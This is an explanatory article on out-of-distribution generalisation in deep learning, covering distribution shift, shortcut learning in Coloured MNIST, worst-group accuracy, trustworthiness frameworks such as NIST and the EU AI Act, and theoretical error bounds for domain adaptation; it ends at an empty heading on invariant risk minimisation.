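# Out-of-distribution generalisation and the trustworthiness of deep learning

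## What it means to generalise beyond the training distribution

Out-of-distribution generalisation is the ability of a machine learning model to perform its task well on data that differ from its training data. Deep learning models are neural networks with many layers. A training procedure adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called parameters, until the network's outputs match the labels that people have attached to a set of examples. Suppose a hospital trains such a network to find pneumonia on its own chest X-rays, and the network does very well on X-rays the hospital had set aside for testing. That result is little evidence of how well the network would work at a second hospital with different scanners and patients. Such differences between training and use are a central problem in trustworthy machine learning, which studies whether people have good reason to rely on these systems.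 Some researchers in the field suspect that failures on new data, unfair treatment of demographic groups and misleading explanations all arise because the model relies on the wrong features of its input.

### One distribution, three sets of data

A developer starts with pairs of an input $x$, such as an image, and a label $y$. The usual theory treats each pair as an independent draw from a single distribution $P(X,Y)$, meaning the source of the data together with its probabilities. A loss function $\ell$ measures how far a prediction $f(x)$ is from the label. Ideally the developer would minimise the expected loss over all of $P$. But $P$ itself is out of reach, so training minimises the average loss on the $n$ examples at hand:

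$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),y_i)$$

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is the standard way to train a model. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compares eight more elaborate methods against it.

Developers normally split their data into training, validation and test sets. In the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) distinguish these sets by what people tune on them and how often. Developers use the training set to fit the model's parameters, updating them every few milliseconds or seconds. They use the validation set to compare candidate models and settle the choices that training leaves open, such as the learning rate or network size, over minutes to days. The test set stands in for actual use. In principle nobody tunes anything on it, but Mucsányi and colleagues point out that a whole field does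 so over months and years, as researchers drop methods that score badly on shared test sets.

The training, validation and test sets usually come from the same distribution, because developers shuffle the data before splitting it. A good test score is therefore evidence only of in-distribution (ID) generalisation. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) object to shuffling, which they write is "not something that Nature does for us". Their example is MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The original digits came from different writers working under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST mixed them so that the training and test sets would contain similar blends of writers. This made the two sets more alike, but it discarded information about what changes from one writer to the next.

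Anyone who wants a model to do well elsewhere has to say where. Arjovsky and colleagues write the target as the worst expected loss over a set $\mathcal{E}$ of environments, or domains, each of which is one identifiable source of data such as a hospital or a camera:

$$R^{\mathrm{OOD}}(f)=\max_{e\in\mathcal{E}}R^{e}(f)$$

Here $R^{e}(f)$ is the expected loss of $f$ in environment $e$. The criterion depends on which environments are in $\mathcal{E}$, and the training data come from only a few of them.

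### How distributions differ

Any joint distribution factors as $P(X)\,P(Y\mid X)$ or as $P(Y)\,P(X\mid Y)$. Statisticians name shifts after the factor that changes. In covariate shift, $P(X)$ changes and $P(Y\mid X)$ stays the same. For example, a driving system trained on daytime video may be used at night, when pedestrians look different but are still pedestrians. In label shift, $P(Y)$ changes and $P(X\mid Y)$ stays the same, so each class looks as it did before. During an influenza wave, for instance, more of the X-rays at a clinic show pneumonia, and a model trained when cases were rare will miss more of them than it should. In concept shift, $P(Y\mid X)$ changes. Mucsányi and colleagues imagine a model that forecasts loungewear sales for a given date. It might have worked well until the Covid lockdowns, when sales on similar dates were far higher.

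This vocabulary is exact, but it leaves out which features of the input are involved, and for image and text models that is usually the interesting part. The textbook therefore adds a division by what is new in the data. Take a system that recognises the staff of an office. In cross-domain generalisation it meets a feature that never occurred in training: person A turns up in a party costume. In cross-bias generalisation every feature is familiar and the combination is new, as when person A puts on person B's jacket. A system that had come to identify B by the jacket will now report B. In adversarial generalisation somebody picks the hardest case on purpose, for instance by wearing a mask of another person's face. (Person A may only want some privacy. "Adversary" implies no malice here.)

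*Rethinking GA²Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) uses two terms from the OoDBench+ benchmark, diversity shift and correlation shift, which match cross-domain and cross-bias fairly well. In a diversity shift, the test inputs come from a region that the training data never covered, and in a correlation shift, a correlation in the training data changes or reverses at test time. Real shifts tend to mix the two. For example, a new hospital can bring both unfamiliar scanners and a different link between scanner type and disease.

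### What a method may know about the new data

Several similar-sounding research problems differ in what the developer may see of the new distribution. In the strict form of OOD generalisation, the developer may see none of it. The literature calls this domain generalisation when the training data come from several known domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz set it up by giving the training procedure labelled examples from domains $1$ to $d$ and then testing on domain $d+1$.

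Domain adaptation relaxes the rule by also giving the developer examples from domain $d+1$ during training, usually without labels. The developer can use them for moment matching, which penalises the network when the mean and variance of its internal activations differ between the old domains and the new one. Mucsányi and colleagues also count methods that use a few labelled examples from the new domain as domain adaptation, so the definition varies slightly between authors. In test-time training, the developer has no examples from the new domain before release, but the model keeps adjusting afterwards using the inputs it receives.

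Detecting unfamiliar inputs is a different task from generalising to them. A detector typically compares an input with what the model learned in training and should flag the input if the two do not fit. Two test sets derived from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, show the difference. ImageNet-C consists of ordinary test photographs with blur, noise and other corruptions, and a good model still labels them correctly. ImageNet-O consists of objects that belong to none of the model's classes, so no available label is right and the model should give a low-confidence output. A model could do well on one test set and badly on the other.

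Developers easily break these rules, often by accident. A developer who trains on three domains and then keeps the learning rate that works best on the fourth has used information about the fourth, so the result no longer measures performance on an unseen domain. Mucsányi and colleagues analyse one published method whose designers made several choices this way.

### Coloured MNIST, worked through

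A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data but may not do so elsewhere, and a shortcut is a decision rule that relies on such a feature. A standard example is a network trained to tell cows from camels. Most cows in photographs stand on grass and most camels on sand, so the network can do well in training by distinguishing green backgrounds from beige ones, but it then fails on a photograph of a cow on a beach.

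Arjovsky and colleagues built a version of the problem that is simple enough to work out by hand. They label MNIST images of the digits 0 to 4 as 0 and those of 5 to 9 as 1, then flip 25% of the labels at random. They colour each digit red or green to match the resulting label, with exceptions in 10% of cases in one training domain, 20% in the other and 90% in the test domain.

Because of the flipped labels, even a perfect reader of digits is right only 75% of the time, and this holds in every domain. A rule that ignores the digit and goes by colour does better in training and collapses at test:

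| Rule | Training domain A | Training domain B | Average in training | Test domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Colour | 90% | 80% | 85% | 10% |

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, reduce the problem to two bits, one for shape and one for colour, and compute what ERM learns. Across the two training domains pooled together, colour is right 85% of the time and shape 75%. When they disagree, either colour is right and shape wrong, with probability 0.85 × 0.25 = 0.2125, or the reverse, with probability 0.15 × 0.75 = 0.1125. Colour is right in about 65% of these disagreements, so the rule with the fewest training errors follows colour every time instead of blending it with shape. At test it is wrong 90% of the time. Its squared loss there is 0.985, compared with 0.375 for the shape rule and 0.5 for a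 model that outputs zero for every image and so makes no prediction.

Trained networks come close to the calculated accuracies. With ERM, Arjovsky and colleagues got 87.4% accuracy in the training domains and 17.1% in the test domain. No rule that uses only shape and colour can be expected to beat 85% in training, so the network had presumably also memorised some of the flipped labels. When they trained on greyscale images, which have no colour to rely on, test accuracy was 73.0%.

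Validation should detect this problem, but the usual procedure favours models that rely on colour. Developers usually set aside part of each training domain, pool those parts, and keep whichever model is most accurate on the pool. Because colour predicts the label in the pool just as it does in the training data, a model that uses colour scores about 85% and one that uses shape scores about 75%, so the developer discards the shape model.

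Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained nine methods with 20 settings each and selected among the settings by validation on the training domains. On the domain with reversed colours, all nine methods scored between 10.0% and 10.5%. One of them was invariant risk minimisation, which Arjovsky and colleagues had designed for this kind of problem. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz instead selected with labelled data from the test domain, invariant risk minimisation reached 65.2% and ERM 30.0%. They do not consider this a fair way to choose a model, because it uses the test labels. But it does show that the search had found models that relied mostly on shape, and that validation on the training domains had rejected them.

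Coloured MNIST is a case of concept shift, because the probability of a label given a coloured digit changes between domains. Shortcuts can also arise without concept shift. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) includes a variant with covariate shift only, in which digits whose colour matches their label are more likely to be selected for the training domains and less likely to be selected for the test domain. The relation between image and label stays the same, but a model can still learn to rely on colour, which fails at test. A developer therefore cannot tell whether a shortcut is present just from knowing which factor of the distribution has changed.

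### Worst-group accuracy

Averages can hide even a failure of this size. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz hold out each of the three colour domains in turn and report an average accuracy of 52.0% for ERM. The individual accuracies are 72.7%, 73.2% and 10.0%, but a reader who sees only the average would think the model is similarly mediocre in all three domains.

The same thing happens inside a single test set. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, divide the examples into groups, one for each combination of a label $y$ and a spurious attribute $a$, and look at the group where the model does worst:

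$$\min_{y,a}\;P\big(f(X)=Y \mid Y=y,\,A=a\big)$$

Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on the group of examples where it performs worst. The Waterbirds dataset consists of photographs of birds pasted onto backgrounds so that most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A network trained with empirical risk minimisation (ERM) correctly classified 97.3% of test images on average, but only 60.0% in its worst group. On photographs of celebrities, where the task was to tell blond hair from dark and gender was the spurious attribute, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. Training accuracy did not reveal the problem in either case, since it was at least 99.9% even in the worst group.

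Coloured MNIST has four groups, one for each combination of label and colour. The colour rule is always right in the two groups where colour matches the label and always wrong in the other two, so its worst-group accuracy is 0%. The shape rule gets 75% in all four. These accuracies are the same in the training and test domains, so a developer who validated on worst-group accuracy would have kept the shape rule without seeing a test image.

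If a new distribution contains the same groups in different proportions, and the distribution within each group is unchanged, average accuracy cannot fall below the accuracy of the worst group. This guarantee covers a useful family of cross-bias shifts, but not shifts that introduce features absent from every group. Computing worst-group accuracy also requires someone to have identified the spurious attribute and labelled the examples for it, so it cannot be done for unknown shortcuts.

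### Who decides which feature is the intended one

People have to decide which attribute the model should learn, and the data often don't help them decide. Mucsányi and colleagues, who write in their textbook that tasks are "always defined by humans", describe datasets in which two features coincide perfectly, for example because each shape always has its own colour. A model can reach 100% accuracy using either feature. Users may want a shape classifier now and a colour classifier next year, both trained on the same images.

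When the training examples don't determine which feature a network uses, the training procedure and the architecture do, and they tend to favour the simpler feature. This tendency is called shortcut bias or simplicity bias. The textbook reports an experiment in which networks favoured colour over scale, scale over shape and shape over orientation, whatever the architecture. A preference for simple functions is also one of the explanations for why large networks generalise so well in-distribution, so the bias is not simply a defect.

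In statistics, a correlation is spurious when neither variable causes the other, a definition that seems to avoid human judgement. Machine learning researchers rarely use it. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, reviewed 287 papers and found 12 that defined the term causally. Far more often, papers called a correlation spurious because it fails to generalise (126 papers), is irrelevant to the task (104), does harm (80) or would not be used by a human (53). Some papers gave several of these reasons.

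The causal definition would not settle the matter, because a correlation can be useful for prediction without being causal. The brightness of the night and the range of the tide both depend on the phase of the moon, and neither causes the other, but a model that predicted tides from brightness might do reasonably well. Formal definitions have a related problem. The survey *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) requires a spurious attribute to be "non-predictive" of the label, but models learn to rely on such attributes because they do predict the label in the training data. The definition therefore only works relative to some other distribution, which a person has to choose.

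Which features are relevant also depends on choices, such as which classes a dataset includes. Bell and Wang discuss an ImageNet photograph of an angler holding up a tench, a kind of fish. ImageNet has a class for tench but none for anglers, so the correct label is "tench" and, by the usual standard, only the pixels of the fish are relevant. If ImageNet had a class for anglers and none for tench, the person would be the object and the fish would be part of the background.

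One paper concludes that spuriousness is "in the eye of the beholder", which goes a little too far. It also describes a pneumonia detector that had learned to spot a metal token, which X-ray technicians lay on the patient in a slightly different place at each hospital. Somebody has to decide that the model's job is to find pneumonia, and at which hospitals. It has been formally proved that the training data alone cannot settle this. But whether the token still predicts pneumonia at the chosen hospitals is then a question of fact, which a test there can answer.

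## How trustworthiness frameworks relate robustness, fairness and explanation

Standards bodies and lawmakers write for all kinds of AI systems, so they cannot specify which features each model should use. Instead, they list properties that a trustworthy system should have and leave developers to balance them. Some machine learning researchers think that learning unintended features causes models to fall short on several of these properties. If so, correcting those features could improve several properties at once.

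### Separate properties in balance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. The framework's chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI: validity and reliability; safety; security and resilience; accountability and transparency; explainability and interpretability; privacy protection; and fairness, which includes managing harmful bias.

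NIST places generalisation under "valid and reliable", which it puts at the base of its list as a necessary condition of trustworthiness. NIST treats robustness and generalisability as the same thing, a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances", including uses not initially anticipated. This is broader than OOD generalisation because NIST also wants a system to limit the harm it does in an unexpected setting. A model that stopped and called for a human could therefore count as partly robust without getting the answer right. Adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model err, come under security.

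NIST expects the characteristics to conflict. For instance, privacy techniques can reduce accuracy when data are sparse, which can affect fairness. Even accuracy and robustness, which both belong to the base, can be "in tension with one another". NIST leaves such conflicts to human judgement about the context and offers no formula for settling them.

NIST is revising the framework, according to a notice on the online edition (NIST, 2023), so the wording may change. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The fairness passage, which begins with "concerns for equality and equity", therefore seems more likely to change than the definition of robustness.

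The European Union's AI Act will make robustness a legal duty for AI systems it classes as high-risk. According to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, developers must design these systems for an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and must declare the accuracy in the instructions for use. Paragraph 4, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* reproduces, requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults or inconsistencies in the system or its environment, and mentions backups and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. The preamble's list of problems also includes "unexpected situations", according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of *Recital 75*. Article 15 mentions bias only in connection with feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs.

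This wording may not cover shortcuts. A pneumonia detector that relies on a metal token in X-rays has no fault in the ordinary sense, because it does what its training data led it to do. A backup network would not help if it had learned to use the same token from the same X-rays. A court might still count a new hospital's practices as an inconsistency in the environment. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte et al. interpret the duty as resilience against disruptions to performance. They find shortcomings in the provisions and a gap between the terms used in law and in machine learning research.

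Article 15 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026. Legislators postponed both dates in May 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. A developer who follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply, but by October 2026 only one such standard had been published, and it covers quality management. Article 15 also requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy and robustness, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 15* explains. What counts as an "appropriate" level will probably depend on those benchmarks and on the missing standards.

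### The single-cause argument

Researchers use such lists too. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) has separate chapters on transparency, explainability, fairness, robustness and privacy. It connects these properties by starting from what the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect, in which many models reach nearly the same accuracy on a task while relying on different features. Those models can differ in robustness and fairness, so a developer can sometimes pick a fairer or more robust model without losing accuracy.

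In *Towards Trustworthy and Aligned Machine Learning*, Liu, Chaudhary and Wang (2023) survey methods for robustness, fairness and interpretability, and hypothesise that the problems in all three areas have the same source, which is that models do not learn the features people expect them to. In their running example, which resembles the cows and camels, a classifier tells sea turtles from tortoises by the blue background, whereas a marine biologist would look at the feet or the shell.

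They draw this as a causal diagram, in which $C$ stands for the features that determine the label, such as feet and shell, and $\tilde{C}$ for the background. Both affect the image $X$, but only $C$ affects the label $Y$. Some unmeasured factor, such as where the photographers went, makes certain values of $C$ and $\tilde{C}$ occur together. ERM can therefore lead a model to use either one to predict $Y$.

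Liu and colleagues apply the same diagram to each property:

- **Robustness.** Accuracy falls when the link between $C$ and $\tilde{C}$ changes. Adversarial examples fit the diagram if $\tilde{C}$ includes patterns that predict the label but that people cannot perceive.
- **Fairness.** A hiring model discriminates when $\tilde{C}$ is ethnicity or gender and the model uses it. Liu and colleagues treat a second problem separately, in which a model works badly for people who are rare in its training data. They liken this one to a shift between domains.
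- **Explanation.** They define interpretability as reporting which features a model uses. An odd explanation may then be a correct report about an odd model.

They are tentative about explanation. They cite work in which adversarially robust vision models learned representations closer to human vision, and other work in which researchers manipulated explanations fairly easily. They conjecture that robust models still fall short because they "are not robust enough yet". This conjecture is hard to refute, because anyone can attribute a robust model's disappointing results to too little robustness.

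Mucsányi and colleagues take a similar view in their textbook. They use "What" for the relation between $X$ and $Y$ in a problem, and "How" for the cues $Z$ that a model bases its predictions on. Ordinary machine learning estimates $P(X,Y)$. They want methods that learn $P(X,Z,Y)$ from the same labelled pairs, but warn that this may not be possible.

Asking how a model makes its predictions naturally connects OOD generalisation with explanation, because both depend on which cue the model used. Fairness fits less well, and the textbook by Mucsányi and colleagues lists it among the core topics left out. They do regard the use of sensitive attributes as a serious problem. But they describe a core concern of fairness as demographic disparity, which is a difference between groups in the proportions of people accepted and rejected. An auditor can measure this disparity from the model's outputs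 without knowing which cues the model used.

### Does a shared cause imply a shared remedy?

The main evidence that Liu and colleagues offer is that researchers in separate subfields arrived at the same training objectives, often independently. One of these objectives is

$$\min_{\theta}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,y)}\Big[\ell\big(f(x;\theta),y\big)-\lambda\,\ell\big(h(f_k(x;\theta);\phi),\,d\big)\Big]$$

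The first term is the usual training loss for a network $f$ with parameters $\theta$. In the second term, $f_k$ is the output of the network's first $k$ layers, and $h$ is another network, with parameters $\phi$, that learns to predict $d$ from that output. Because of the minus sign, $f$ does better on the objective when $h$ does worse, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this term. The method is used for domain generalisation if $d$ is the hospital that an X-ray came from, and for fairness if $d$ is the patient's sex.

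Another recurring objective is to train on the worst variant $x'$ of each input within some distance $\epsilon$ of the original:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,y)}\;\max_{x':\,\mathrm{dist}(x',x)\le\epsilon}\ell\big(f(x';\theta),y\big)$$

This is adversarial training. Methods that convert training images into the style of another domain have much the same form.

The same kind of method can be used on both problems, but applying it to one need not help with the other. Somebody still has to choose $d$ in the first objective, and a network that hides the hospital from $h$ may still encode the patient's sex. A developer may therefore have to apply the method separately to each unwanted feature, with labels for each.

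Training a network so that its inner layers reveal nothing about the source of the data can also make it less accurate. Suppose two hospitals contribute equal numbers of X-rays, and pneumonia appears in 10% of those from hospital A and 40% of those from hospital B. Then 80% of the pneumonia cases come from B, so even a perfect diagnosis gives some information about the hospital. A network whose inner layers contain no such information cannot diagnose perfectly. Liu and colleagues mention work that finds the first objective insufficient, most of which assumes label shift (a difference in class frequencies, as in this example). They leave that work and privacy outside the scope of their survey, so some of the unity they find comes from what they chose to include.

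Explanation is the hardest property to fit into the framework. Liu and colleagues' formula for it searches for the change to an input that most affects a trained model's output. This resembles the inner step of adversarial training, but no outer step adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$. The formula could therefore reveal that a turtle classifier relies on blue water, but it would not correct that reliance. Liu and colleagues concede that this formula gives less mathematical guidance than those for the other properties.

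### Can a causally relevant feature be unfair to use?

A model can generalise well and still be unfair. Suppose an employer wants to predict how many hours each applicant will work next year, and pregnancy lowers that number at every branch of the company. Because this relation is causal and stable rather than a shortcut, a model that uses pregnancy should work well at a new branch, and many people would still consider it unfair to reject applicants on that basis. Conversely, a model that recognises cows by the grass behind them will fail on cows photographed on a beach, but that is not unfair to anyone.

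Liu and colleagues accept the general point. They put "causal" and "spurious" in quotation marks and note that the features preferred for fairness need not be causal in the usual sense, although the mathematical tools can be the same. This weakens the hypothesis considerably, because "the model learned undesired features" can then describe two different faults: using features that fail in other settings, which is a robustness problem, or using features that are unjust to use, which is a fairness problem. Bell and Wang's review found the same ambiguity in how papers use the word "spurious".

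The diagram also excludes some sources of unfairness. Liu and colleagues assume that $Y$ is the true label and depends only on $C$. In data about past hiring, though, $Y$ is often a decision by someone who may have been prejudiced. If they were, the diagram needs an arrow from $\tilde{C}$ to $Y$. Liu and colleagues discuss such a diagram and note that a model trained on $X$ and $Y$ alone cannot distinguish it from their own. Even a model that predicted those labels perfectly at every site would reproduce the prejudice.

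NIST's account of bias is broader still, because it includes the norms of organisations that use AI and how people interpret its output. NIST gives the example of a system whose predictions are roughly balanced across demographic groups but which people with disabilities cannot use, a problem that changing the model's features would not fix.

### Robust against what?

Liu and colleagues argue that any study of robustness has to specify what the model is robust against. In their example, two decision boundaries separate triangles from circles equally well in the training data, but each is correct for a different test domain. Neither can be called robust until someone has chosen the domain. They add that a study of security must sometimes also specify to what degree the model is robust, since an attacker who could change an image without limit could turn it into a picture of something else.

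Researchers often don't specify which circumstances a robust model should handle. Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues (2022), in *A.I. Robustness*, summarised 380 papers and concluded that robustness is "ill-defined". The general definition they found concerns errors in a model's parameters, which is quite different from NIST's definition of maintaining performance under a variety of circumstances. Most of the work they reviewed concerned deliberate attacks, and they found little on natural changes such as noise in low light. The "performance" that a robust model is supposed to maintain meant accuracy in some papers and running time in others.

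It is hard to say whether robustness and fairness go together. Tocchetti and colleagues describe two studies with different results. Xu and colleagues showed that adversarial training can produce large disparities in accuracy between groups of data. Pruksachatkun and colleagues found that text classifiers became fairer with methods for certified robustness, a guarantee that certain changes to the input, in this case word substitutions, will not alter the prediction. The two results are compatible because they concern different changes to the input and different measures of fairness. Benz and colleagues also report a conflict between robustness and fairness, but they compared accuracy across the classes that a model predicts, which need not correspond to groups of people.

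### Five properties of the same models

In *An Empirical Study of Accuracy, Fairness, Explainability, Distributional Robustness, and Adversarial Robustness*, Singh, Varshney and colleagues (2021) measured all five properties on the same models. They used eight datasets in table form, with tasks such as predicting mortgage approval, poverty or heart disease. They trained four types of model on each dataset: gradient boosting and random forests, which combine many decision trees; logistic regression, which adds up weighted attributes; and a multilayer perceptron, a simple neural network.

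They measured fairness by disparate impact, the rate of favourable predictions in the unprivileged group divided by the rate in the privileged group, so that 1 means equal rates. They explained predictions with LIME, an attribution method, which scores how much each part of an input contributed to a prediction. They called an explanation faithful if its scores correlated with the actual effect of each attribute on the model's confidence. They measured adversarial robustness as the average size of the smallest change an attacker had to make to a record to alter the prediction. For seven of the datasets, they created a distribution shift by holding back part of the data for testing. For example, they trained the poverty models on urban Mexican households and tested them on rural ones.

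No kind of model did well on everything:

| Model | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy (for data with a rare outcome) | Faithfulness | Adversarial robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | Best on 7 of 8 datasets | Usually among the worst | Poor | Among the best |
| Random forest | Good, often not the best | Good on most datasets | Usually second best | Among the best |
| Logistic regression | Relatively poor | Often good | Usually best | Relatively poor |
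| Multilayer perceptron | Usually poor | Better, mainly on larger datasets | Usually worst | Often worst |

The models did not rank consistently on fairness. On the mortgage data, disparate impact was 0.25 for logistic regression and 0.95 for gradient boosting. On a Portuguese bank's data, two of the models were biased against young people and the other two against older people.

Singh and colleagues then reweighted the training examples to weaken the link between group and outcome, which is close to the remedy implied by the single-cause argument. Fairness improved substantially in every case, but the other properties did not. Accuracy tended to fall, slightly for the tree-based models and often more for the perceptron. Adversarial robustness also tended to fall, sometimes markedly. These results count against the idea that one correction improves everything, but not against the more modest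 view that removing a feature protects a model only against changes in that feature.

Under distribution shift, accuracy dropped by 10–15% for some models and datasets, faithfulness usually declined a little, and both fairness and adversarial robustness declined a lot. Robustness to shift did not always come with adversarial robustness, however. Gradient boosting kept its accuracy best under shift, but its adversarial robustness was among the worst affected.

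A single cause would produce a shared decline, but so could other things. Disparate impact depends on how common the outcome really is in each group. On an income dataset, Singh and colleagues trained on people from the United States, among whom 13.9% of non-white and 26.9% of white people earned more than $50,000 a year. They tested on people from other countries, where the figures were 23% and 17.4%. A model that predicted every income correctly would have a disparate impact of 0.52 on the first population and 1.32 on the second, without relying on any wrong feature. In the heart data, the disease was about half as common among the younger patients, so perfectly accurate diagnoses would also look unfair by this measure.

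The study is weak evidence about deep learning because only one of the four model types is a neural network, none of the data are images or text, and each measurement of adversarial robustness used 20 records. Singh and colleagues also did not measure how much each model relied on a spurious feature, so they could not check whether the models that relied on one most were also the least robust or the least fair. Their results do show that a good score on one property is a poor guide to the others.

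### The claim to be tested

The broadest version of the single-cause claim is nearly true by definition. If "undesired features" means any features that lead to bad results, then any feature that leads to a bad result is undesired, and no experiment could show otherwise.

A narrower version of the claim makes predictions about a model that relies on one identified spurious feature, such as the token in the X-rays, when that feature is more common in one group of patients than in another. If developers reduce the model's reliance on the feature and change as little else as possible, accuracy should rise at hospitals that place the token differently. The fairness gap (the difference in error rates between the two groups) should also shrink, and attributions should move from the token to the lungs. If the properties are as separate as NIST's list suggests, one of these changes could easily happen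 without the others.

Even if all three happened, the shared cause might explain only a small part of the failures seen in practice. Blurred images, groups with too few examples and prejudiced labels can cause failures even in a model that doesn't rely on spurious features. Studies therefore need to test whether reliance on spurious features accounts for most failures of robustness, fairness and explanation, and whether reducing it improves all three in the same model.

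## What theory proves about unseen distributions

Training data can fit two rules equally well even when the rules give opposite answers at the next hospital. Suppose that every pneumonia patient in a hospital's training data has a cloudy patch on the lung and a metal token on the left of the X-ray, and that every healthy patient has neither. A new hospital then sends two X-rays in which these features come apart:

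| X-ray | Cloudy patch | Token on left | Label | Prediction from patch | Prediction from token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (training) | Yes | Yes | Pneumonia | Pneumonia | Pneumonia |
| 2 (training) | No | No | Healthy | Healthy | Healthy |
| 3 (new hospital) | Yes | No | Unknown | Pneumonia | Healthy |
| 4 (new hospital) | No | Yes | Unknown | Healthy | Pneumonia |

No algorithm can determine from X-rays 1 and 2 which rule will hold for X-rays 3 and 4, even with a million more examples like the first two. Statisticians call this non-identifiability. The new X-rays could have any of four pairs of labels, all compatible with the training data. An algorithm's predictions will be wrong on both X-rays for one of those pairs, and right exactly half the time when averaged over all four. An algorithm that does better must have a built-in bias that happens to suit the new hospital.

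The competing rule can be implausible. In *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) imagine a network trained to tell cats from dogs on photographs whose top-left pixel is always red. The network could learn to recognise the animals, or to recognise them and swap the two answers whenever the pixel is not red. Nobody expects a real network to learn the second rule, but classical learning theory cannot explain why it doesn't. Aaronson and colleagues suggest preferring rules that depend on few features. This preference excludes the swapping rule, which depends on the pixel as well as the animal. It does not help with the X-rays, because the patch rule and the token rule use one feature each.

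### A bound on the error in a new domain

A developer who has some unlabelled data from the new hospital can say a little more. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a source domain $S$, which supplies labelled training data, and a target domain $T$, where the model will be used. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of models that training could produce. Then for every model $h$ in $\mathcal{H}$,

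$$\mathrm{err}_T(h)\;\le\;\mathrm{err}_S(h)+\tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T)+\lambda$$

Here $\mathrm{err}_S(h)$ and $\mathrm{err}_T(h)$ are the model's error rates in the source domain $S$ and the target domain $T$. The divergence $d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$ is twice the largest difference, over all pairs of models in $\mathcal{H}$, between how often the two models disagree in $S$ and how often they disagree in $T$. The last term, $\lambda$, is the sum of the source and target errors of the best joint predictor, the single model in $\mathcal{H}$ for which that sum is smallest.

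The proof compares $h$ with the best joint predictor, $h^*$. Whenever $h$ is wrong in the target domain $T$, either $h^*$ is wrong too or the two models disagree, so $\mathrm{err}_T(h)$ is at most $\mathrm{err}_T(h^*)$ plus their rate of disagreement in $T$. That rate is at most their rate of disagreement in the source domain $S$ plus half the divergence. In $S$ they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most $\mathrm{err}_S(h)+\mathrm{err}_S(h^*)$. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

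Suppose a model trained at one hospital has 5% error there, half the divergence between that hospital and a second is 30%, and the best joint predictor has 2% error at the first hospital and 3% at the second. The bound on the model's error at the second hospital is then 5% + 30% + 5% = 40%. Its true error there might be 6%, but the theorem guarantees only that it is at most 40%.

Ben-David and colleagues estimate the divergence by training a classifier to tell which domain an input came from. (Strictly, the classifier must mark where two models in $\mathcal{H}$ disagree.) If the best such classifier identifies the hospital correctly 65% of the time, given equal numbers of X-rays from each, half the divergence is 30%. If it is right 95% of the time, half the divergence is 90%, and the bound in the example rises to 100%, which guarantees nothing. Different scanners could easily make two hospitals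 that recognisable without making diagnosis any harder. Aaronson and colleagues point out that a single pixel that changes between training and test can push the divergence to its maximum.

Ranking models by the bound can also give the wrong order. If $\mathcal{H}$ contained only the colour and shape rules from Coloured MNIST, the bound would be 102.5% for the colour rule and 112.5% for the shape rule, although their true test errors are 90% and 25% respectively.

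A developer also cannot calculate $\lambda$ without labels from the target domain, and with enough of those labels they could measure the model's error directly. Estimating the divergence from a finite sample adds another term to the theorem's bound. This term grows with the VC dimension of $\mathcal{H}$, which is the largest number of inputs that the models can label in every possible way. With a VC dimension of 1,000 and 100,000 unlabelled images from each hospital, the term is about 198 percentage points at 95% confidence, and modern networks have far larger VC dimensions.

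Later bounds have much the same problem. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, list 25 published bounds and report that none of the original papers computed the whole bound. They adapted four for neural networks and tested them on digit images and X-rays. They chose favourable conditions, in which the relation between image and label stayed fixed and every kind of target image could also occur in the source data. All four bounds on the error still exceeded 100%. Some became informative when the researchers used part of the training data to estimate in advance where the network's parameters would end up, which reduces the penalty for a large network.

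Another approach considers only the model that the developer wants to use, rather than every pair of models. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with that model on source data and disagree with it on unlabelled target data. If the best critic can't disagree much, they conclude that the model's error there is probably low. This assumes that the true labels disagree with the model's predictions no more than the critic does. The bound held in nearly all their tests on image datasets and stayed informative even when accuracy fell by as much as 70%.

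This is probably the most usable of these bounds, but it cannot overcome non-identifiability. If a model relies on the cloudy patch, a critic that relies on the token would match its predictions on every training X-ray and differ on both new ones, so the bound would be high even if cloudy patches do indicate pneumonia at the new hospital.

### Invariant risk minimisation

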